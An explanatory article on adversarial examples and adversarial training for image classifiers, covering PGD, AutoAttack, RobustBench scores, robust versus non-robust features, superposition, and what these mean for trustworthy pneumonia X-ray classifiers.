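# Do adversarially robust models learn meaningful features, and what would make them trustworthy in medicine?

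## What do robustness and faithful features mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn whatever patterns predict the labels in a set of training examples. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes to an image too small for people to see can make such a network return a wrong label. Adversarial training, the most widely studied remedy, trains the network on versions of its training images altered by the most damaging small changes, so that those changes no longer cause errors.

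The remedy also raised the hope that a network that no longer reacts to differences people cannot see might react instead to the things they do see. That would matter a great deal in medicine, even without attackers, because a clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on signs of the disease.

A classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays could use lung opacity, the whitish area where fluid and inflammation have replaced air. It could also use the marker that a radiographer places at the edge of the picture, if one hospital has its own style of marker and treats more pneumonia patients than the others. Or it could use a pattern of pixel differences too slight for anyone to notice. Each of these can produce high accuracy on X-rays from the same hospitals, so accuracy alone does not show which one the classifier uses.

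In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that imperceptible patterns in X-rays carry real information about pneumonia. They took a trained pneumonia classifier and altered its training X-rays, by amounts too small to see, until the classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label. They then replaced each image's original label with the random one. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with the labels scrambled. Yet a new network trained only on this set reached 81.62% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on unaltered X-rays with their true labels, where guessing gives 50%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so this figure applies to thumbnails, not clinical radiographs.

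### Loss, input gradient and adversarial example

An image *x* is a long list of pixel values, and *y* is its true label. The classifier *f* uses adjustable numbers called weights, written θ, to turn *x* into a probability for each possible label. The loss *L* measures how bad that output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is 0.05 when the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, and 3.9 when it gives 2%. Ordinary training computes how the loss would change with each weight and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss across the training set.

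The same calculus works when the weights are fixed and the pixels vary. The input gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, which tells us whether slightly brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Attackers use it to find damaging changes to the image. Researchers also display the gradient as a picture, usually using the predicted class's score instead of the loss, and this is the simplest kind of saliency map.

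An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies it: the set of changes an attacker may make. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the two conditions on a change δ in the standard form:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

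The left-hand condition requires the classifier's most probable label to be wrong, and the right-hand condition limits the size of the change. The norm, marked by *p*, determines how to measure that size. With *p* = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel changes. With *p* = ∞, the most common choice for images, it is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A common limit is ε = 4/255 in the ∞ norm. Ordinary image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which software then rescales to run from 0 to 1. So a limit of 4/255 allows each pixel to become up to four grey levels lighter or darker, about 1.6% of the range. All the pixels may change at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

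That last point explains why such small changes can have such large effects. For small δ the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the change times the slope. The attacker maximises this sum by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

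A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 terms in that sum. If the average slope is only 0.005, the loss rises by about 3.9, and the probability the classifier assigns to the right answer falls from 95% to about 2%. The slopes do not stay constant in a real network, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training makes the average loss small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image that the threat model allows. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits the now standard formulation to Madry and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2018:

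$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker who, with the weights fixed, finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The minimum outside represents the trainer, who looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case changes.

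Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker in fact climbs the loss; the name comes from the general method.) PGD starts from the original image or from a random point within the limit, and repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big).$$

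The pixel starts at 120, and the step size α is one grey level. The attacker computes the input gradient at the current image. If the slope at this pixel is positive, brightening it raises the loss, so the attacker moves it to 121; if the slope is negative, the attacker moves it to 119. Every other pixel moves by the same rule. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range and keeps all values between black and white. After four upward moves the pixel is at 124, the top of its range, so a fifth would leave it there. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step because the slopes change as the image changes, which makes PGD stronger than one large step along the initial gradient.

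The number and size of the steps matter. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests its models with 20 and with 100 steps of size ε/10. Twenty such steps can move a pixel across its whole permitted range. Training usually uses fewer steps, since each one requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Mouton and colleagues used ten. Once PGD has produced the altered images, the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The attack then starts again on the next batch, against the updated weights.

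Mouton and colleagues used TRADES, a popular variant of the objective. It sums the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a penalty, weighted by a factor β that they set to 5, for any difference between the classifier's output probabilities before and after the attack. TRADES thus explicitly penalizes a model for changing its answer when the image has barely changed, which the standard objective does only implicitly. Neither objective has a separate term that requires the answer to change when the disease disappears from the image. Both rely on the labels for that, as ordinary training does.

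### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the current scores

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. In practice, researchers estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly.

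Most such counts use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, to make the results comparable. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One is designed to raise cross-entropy, and the other to raise the "difference of logits ratio", which compares the model's raw scores for competing labels (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*). The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

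An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. In a demonstration in the documentation of RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, a model classified 46 of 50 photographs correctly. APGD with cross-entropy caused it to misclassify 19 of those, and the other version of APGD caused it to misclassify one of the remaining 27. That left 26 robust images, or 52% of the original 50, compared with 58% under a simple PGD attack.

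In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models on which gradient-based attacks work as intended. A model must have input gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust.

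The table lists the leading entries alongside models without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Both leaderboards use the ∞ norm.

| Test set and ε | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
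| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training in 2018 (WideResNet-34-10) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Current leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Current leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 leader is a much larger network than the 2018 model, and its makers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. The leaderboard also omits a larger network, reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), that was trained on a web-scale collection of images and beat the previous ∞-norm record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack.

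In the ImageNet rows, the robust model has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, but it uses Swin-L, a far more capable design than ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard with an ordinary model of matching design, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 7.9 points among the 41 models for which he had an exact match. In a hospital, lower clean accuracy means more errors on ordinary patients' images, which nobody has tampered with.

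### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

One successful attack proves that an image is not robustly classified, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because another allowed change might have worked. With ε = 4/255, each pixel can take up to nine whole-number values. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of allowed variants has nearly 48,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, someone may still find a more powerful attack, so the share of test images classified correctly under today's attacks is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy on the test set.

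The overstatement of robust accuracy is sometimes small. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list scores for four robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 photographs. A Swin-L model scored 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, while a ResNet-101 scored 46.5% and 42.2%. Published claims have often overstated robust accuracy by much more. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's inventors ran it on more than 50 published defences, it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than ten points.

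A frequent cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the input gradient useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. An extreme case is Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference accepted for 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the masking to a bug in the evaluation code and reduced the robust accuracy to 0% by correcting a single line.

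AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already robust network, reached 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would rank it first. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated, so MeanSparse is second there, whereas Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack score and names it the most robust.

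A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof that no allowed change to an image can alter the network's answer. Such proofs exist for some networks, but these networks are less accurate. One small network on the same leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

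### Faithful features, faithful explanations and plausible ones

The discussion so far covers only whether the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. Whether the model uses the right evidence is a separate question that needs its own terms.

Mouton and colleagues use "feature" to mean a function that turns an image into a number that rises and falls with the label. A feature is semantically faithful if it responds to changes in the content that people, or experts in the field, count as evidence for that label. This can be tested on the pneumonia classifier. Removing the opacity from the image should lower the number, while moving the marker or swapping it for another hospital's should leave the number unchanged. Robustness covers only a small part of this, namely stability under changes of a few grey levels.

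The word "faithful" has a different meaning when it describes an explanation. A faithful explanation shows what the model used, whether or not the model should have used it. It differs from a plausible explanation, which looks right to a person but may not be true of the model. If the classifier relies on the hospital's marker, a saliency map that highlights the marker is a faithful explanation of an unfaithful feature, and a radiologist who sees it will rightly distrust the model. A map that highlights the lower lung would look much more plausible but would mislead the radiologist. Conversely, a classifier may respond correctly to opacity while its saliency map looks like noise.

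An example from Mouton and colleagues shows how easily these notions can be confused. They compare saliency maps from a robust model and an ordinary one for a CT slice through the right kidney. The robust model's map concentrates on anatomy around the kidney and hardly changes under attack, while the ordinary model's map looks almost like noise. This makes the robust model's map more plausible, but it does not establish that the model's prediction would change if the kidney were different, as a semantically faithful feature would require.

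### Four kinds of feature

A robust feature still predicts the label under every allowed change to the image. A non-robust feature also predicts the label, but an allowed change can make it predict the wrong one. A core feature is part of what makes the label true, while a spurious feature, or shortcut, is only correlated with the label in the training data. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. The examples assume that allowed changes are limited to four grey levels.

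| | Core: part of what makes the label true | Spurious: only goes with the label in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | A dense opacity that fills the lower part of a lung and stands out from healthy lung by dozens of grey levels | A hospital's marker, bright white on a nearly black background |
| **Non-robust** | The faint haze of an early pneumonia, two or three grey levels lighter than the lung around it | A trace of one scanner's noise or image compression, where that scanner serves the ward with the sickest patients |

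People tend to forget the lower left cell. A feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it, so a faint trace of disease can be non-robust too. Many other non-robust features are probably what researchers often describe, noise-like patterns that mean nothing to a person. A network reached 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays from non-robust features alone, which shows that such features predict the label, but not how much of that result came from the lungs and how much from the equipment. Some of these features could even be real signs of disease that medicine has not yet recognised, which would make them core but not semantically faithful.

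An attack benchmark shows which row of this table a classifier belongs in, but not which column. It takes a model, a set of labelled images and a limit on changes, and none of these records which part of an image made its label true. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients, with the marker on 475 of the pneumonia images and 25 of the others. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever it detects the marker is right 950 times. Changes of four grey levels can't erase a white marker from a black corner or draw a convincing new one, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also 95%. At a hospital that does not use the marker, the same classifier would classify every patient as healthy.

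Suppose another classifier relies on the faint haze and is right on 900 of 1,000 unaltered images. On the same test, its robust accuracy falls towards zero, because an attacker can remove the haze from sick patients' images and add it to healthy patients' images. The benchmark would rank this classifier far below the marker detector. A stricter threat model, with a larger ε, would not correct the ranking, because the low-contrast signs of disease become non-robust at a much smaller ε than the marker does.

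## What does adversarial training remove from a model?

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however slight, while adversarial training penalises it for using patterns that an attacker can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the best-known account of adversarial examples, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that an ordinary network fails under attack because it has learned patterns that are too faint for people to see but do predict the label, on new images as well as training images. Adversarial training makes the network stop using them. If those patterns are meaningless, the network should then rely more on what people see, but if some are faint signs of disease, it has lost evidence for a diagnosis.

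### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with *y* = +1 for pneumonia and *y* = −1 for healthy lungs. Each feature *f* is scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call it ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho .$$

The product is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label, so its average measures how closely the two go together. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average stays at γ or higher after an attacker has done the worst that the threat model Δ allows to each image:

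$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. For example, a feature whose average product with the label is 0.3 is robust if an attacker can lower that average by at most 0.1. It is non-robust if the attacker can lower the average by 0.5, to −0.2, because the feature then points to the wrong class on average.

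In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and returns the sign. The ordinary loss depends only on how useful the features are, so minimizing it weights robust and non-robust features by the same standard. The adversarial loss rises when the classifier puts weight on a feature that an attacker can reverse.

### One strong feature against 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model to show what adversarial training does to a classifier. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

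A single weak feature is nearly useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 independent weak features shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label, three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is almost five points more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

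Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the weak features' natural spread of 1, but it is enough to move each of their means from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. Their average then looks like the opposite class's, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature shrinks in size from 1 to 0.94 at most, so it keeps its sign and still matches the label 95% of the time.

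No classifier can have both near-perfect clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. In unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the label in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these contradictory cases. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label. In the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, the strong and weak features now disagree, just as they did in the contradictory cases. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the maximum is 76%.

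Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a standard kind of linear classifier when the weak features are slightly more informative (means of at least 0.04 in this example). Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both because it discards all the weak features and keeps the strong one.

Nothing in the model requires the strong feature to be the meaningful one. If the strong feature is a dense opacity and the weak features are scanner noise, adversarial training would make the classifier rely on the opacity, as its advocates hope. But the strong feature could also be a hospital's marker, and the weak features could be the pixels of a 100-by-100 patch of lung, each slightly brighter in pneumonia patients. The arithmetic is the same, so adversarial training would turn a classifier that relies on the lung into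 one that relies on the marker.

Real networks needn't drop features all at once. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and the attacker's limit is on Euclidean length. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Take a wide direction with class means at ±1 and variance 1, and a narrow one with means at ±0.1 and variance 0.01. The two are equally informative, but the narrow one gets a weight of 10 and the wide one a weight of 1. Adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces the true variances, Σ, with larger ones:

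$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where λ falls as the permitted attack grows. With λ = 4, chosen for illustration, the narrow direction's weight drops from 10 to 0.33 and the wide one's from 1 to 0.69. So a feature loses weight when its classes lie close together by the attacker's ruler, even if it separates them just as well.

### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

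To test the account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a training set in which only robust features predict the label. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used the activations of its second-to-last layer as its features, since the final layer only computes weighted sums of them. Then they rebuilt every training image from those activations. For a photograph of a dog, they started from a randomly chosen training image, perhaps of a ship, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's activations matched those for the dog. They labeled the new image "dog". Because the starting image was random, anything left of the ship had no systematic link to the label.

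They trained a new network on the rebuilt images without attacks and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated this with images rebuilt from an ordinary network's activations. The attack limits below are Euclidean distances. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
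|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it withstood many attacks. Its architecture and training method were ordinary, so those alone can't make a network fragile; the training images matter too.

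Stronger tests have widened the gap between 21.85% and 70.90%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built similar datasets and attacked networks trained on them, within 4/255 in the ∞ norm. One network scored 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Training on rebuilt data evidently reproduces only part of the effect of adversarial training.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

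The other construction is meant to produce a training set in which only non-robust features predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then labeled the image with that class. For CIFAR-10, they limited each change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Mouton and colleagues later applied the same method to pneumonia X-rays.

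In one version they drew the target at random. A new network trained on that set reached 63.3% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. In the other version each class had a fixed target, so every cat, for instance, was labeled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call the cats in the test set deer and score close to zero. A network trained on this set scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

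The fixed-target result is the better evidence, although its score is lower. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so an attack that shifts them even slightly towards the target creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. Goh measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear classifier on only the provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% on the real test set when trained on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, below chance, when trained on the fixed-target set. Leakage therefore can't account for the fixed-target score of 43.7%.

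The fixed-target set also helps with a weakness in the definitions. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every data set has such features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that behaves identically on natural images. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructs such a feature by adding to a robust, useful feature a quantity that predicts nothing but that an attacker can easily move. The sum counts as useful and non-robust under the definitions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that their definitions allow such mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out. An attack on such a mixture would move only the useless part, so the new network would learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test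 set.

So ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that small changes can reverse, and ordinary networks use them. Some adversarial examples may work in other ways.

### Attacks that carry no features

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but contain nothing another network can learn from. He attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a modified version of PGD. Each step raised the network's score for the target class while keeping ten separately trained ResNet-18s confident in the true class. A change that reversed a predictive pattern in the data should lower the other ten networks' confidence in the true class, so the modified attack avoids such changes.

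Under an ∞-norm limit of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and its examples also made a freshly trained network choose the target class 52.1% of the time. The modified attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the attacked network but only 0.8% of the time on the fresh one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on the PGD examples scored 23.7% on the real test set. A network trained on examples from the modified attack scored 2.5% and returned the shifted label for 75.9% of test images, because it had learned to match the visible content to the labels it was given.

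He also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data don't require it. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. For a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

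Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, only that the ones that do would remain even if every bug were fixed. That seems right, and it leaves open how much adversarial training helps by changing the features and how much by fixing bugs.

To separate the two, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks for each one they attacked, in the same way but from different random starting weights. They measured how much the attack on an image changed the four networks' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' output as much as a real change of class typically would. A score near 0 means that their output hardly changes, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example a bug.

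Against an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at ε = 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Many successful attacks at the smaller ε exploit bugs specific to one network, while almost all of those at the larger ε exploit features that the other networks share. For an adversarially trained network, the same shift happened at a much larger ε, with 36.6% of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Altering the shared features took an average change of about 3 grey levels for ordinary networks and 13 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had therefore changed the features as well as suppressing bugs.

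Sharpness-aware minimisation, a different training method, did only one of these. It keeps the loss low when the network's weights, rather than the image's pixels, change slightly. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3 grey levels. So a gain in robust accuracy, at least against very small attacks, does not prove that a network has started to rely on different features.

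The measure assumes that networks trained the same way learn similar patterns. If one network learns a real pattern that the other four miss, the measure counts an attack on that pattern as a bug.

Using the same measure, Crawford and colleagues examined why rebuilt images are a poor substitute for adversarial training. Their network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.10, so few of them exploited bugs. The network had again learned non-robust features, from images meant to contain none. When they rebuilt the images once more, this time from the new network's activations, the results looked mostly like their starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The researchers argue that a feature depends on both what an image contains and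 how a network processes it, so a clean data set can't determine which features a network will use.

### Are the removed features meaningless?

Li and colleagues think that non-robust features are hardly features at all. They reason that a pattern that carries real information about an image should help a network whatever task it trains on. They took sets of images rebuilt from robust and from ordinary networks, and trained networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary classification, and the other three used no labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images.

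In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from robust networks kept 79.1% of the original accuracy, while those rebuilt from ordinary networks kept 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one kind of training.

The way the images were constructed may account for some of the gap. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network still looks like its random starting image, and a method without labels will probably learn that visible content, which is unrelated to the label. The test also doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. A white marker in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see and easy to fill in, so I expect all four kinds of training to pick it up.

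*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reached a more worrying conclusion for medicine. It suggests that many non-robust features respond to small details of meaningful things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These details are part of the animal, even though they look like noise in isolation and a small change can erase them.

To test this, they trained networks on the sets that look mislabelled, which should teach only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks could only guess. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained with random targets scored 23.4% and the one trained with fixed targets 14.3%. With nine ImageNet classes, where guessing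 gives 11.1%, the scores were 28.6% and 24.4%. Goh's leakage can't explain the fixed-target scores, because any visible feature learned from that set would push the score below chance. The margin above chance is small on CIFAR-10, but large enough on ImageNet to be hard to dismiss.

If Springer and colleagues are right, adversarial training stops a model from using some evidence that a person would accept as genuine once shown it. The faint haze of early pneumonia and fine textures in tissue are obvious candidates.

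In their experiments, an ordinary network scored 79.9% on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a mildly robust network, but only 58.3% on images rebuilt from another ordinary network. It evidently responded to many of the robust network's features without any adversarial training, and to fewer of the other ordinary network's. Much of the difference between robust and ordinary networks may therefore be that the robust ones have stopped using some features.

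Adversarial attacks give further evidence that robust networks resemble one another. Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples fool other networks more often when they are made on slightly robust networks than on ordinary ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same pattern with adversarially trained networks drawn from a collection of 36 architectures, and they take this as a sign that such networks share robust features. Shared features need not be meaningful, though, because networks trained on the same hospital's X-rays could all rely on that hospital's marker.

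### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer with 20 neurons has room for 20 directions at right angles to one another, and so for 20 features that don't interfere. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can hold many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is superposition, and its price is interference. The reading for feature *j*, whose direction is *v<sub>j</sub>*, is

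$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i^{\top}v_j),$$

where *h* is the layer's activation and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i*. Suppose that the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by 0.1 adds only 0.01 apiece to the dog reading, but 0.5 in total. Natural images rarely contain such a combination. It would also look like noise, because the 50 features have nothing to do with dogs.

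Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable. They then trained the networks adversarially, and superposition fell. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. These reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of non-robust networks, as one would expect if fewer features overlapped. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis note that nobody can change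 superposition directly in a network of this kind, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made the prediction more exact in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In small networks whose feature directions they knew, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between those directions and compared it with the attack that PGD found. The two attacks had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0 for random changes. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause, and that their explanation complements the one based on non-robust features.

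Ilyas and colleagues describe an attack pattern as a predictive pattern in the data. On the superposition account, it can be a combination of genuine features that are connected only because the network stored them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis argue that this also explains why a new network can learn from the mislabelled-looking sets, since the attack patterns in them are made of useful features. On this account, adversarial training would leave a network with fewer, better-separated features, but it would also reduce the network's capacity.

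*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examines which features adversarial training removes, using toy models in which the researchers made a known subset of the features non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly that subset at every level of sparsity they tried. At two of those levels, an ordinary network had room for all the features and dropped none, so lack of space can't have been the reason, and being non-robust was enough on its own for a feature to be removed.

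## Do the gradients of robust models show what the models use?

Adversarial training makes a network stop using patterns that small changes to the input can reverse. The first evidence that the remaining patterns mean something to people came from Tsipras and colleagues, who made images of the input gradients of networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers had only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes, so the resemblance to the object did not come from image processing.

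They then attacked both kinds of network with an ε far larger than the one used in training. The ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original, while the robust network's often looked like photographs of another class.

Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory and suggested that, because people don't notice the changes the threat model allows, a network trained to ignore them becomes more like human vision. But this explanation covers only what the network ignores, and a classifier that detects a hospital's marker also ignores changes of a few grey levels.

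### Rebuilding and generating images

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the procedure with which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt training images. It changes a photograph *x*<sub>1</sub> until its representation *R*, the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, matches that of another photograph, *x*<sub>2</sub>:

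$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like *x*<sub>1</sub>. With a robust network, it came to look like *x*<sub>2</sub>.

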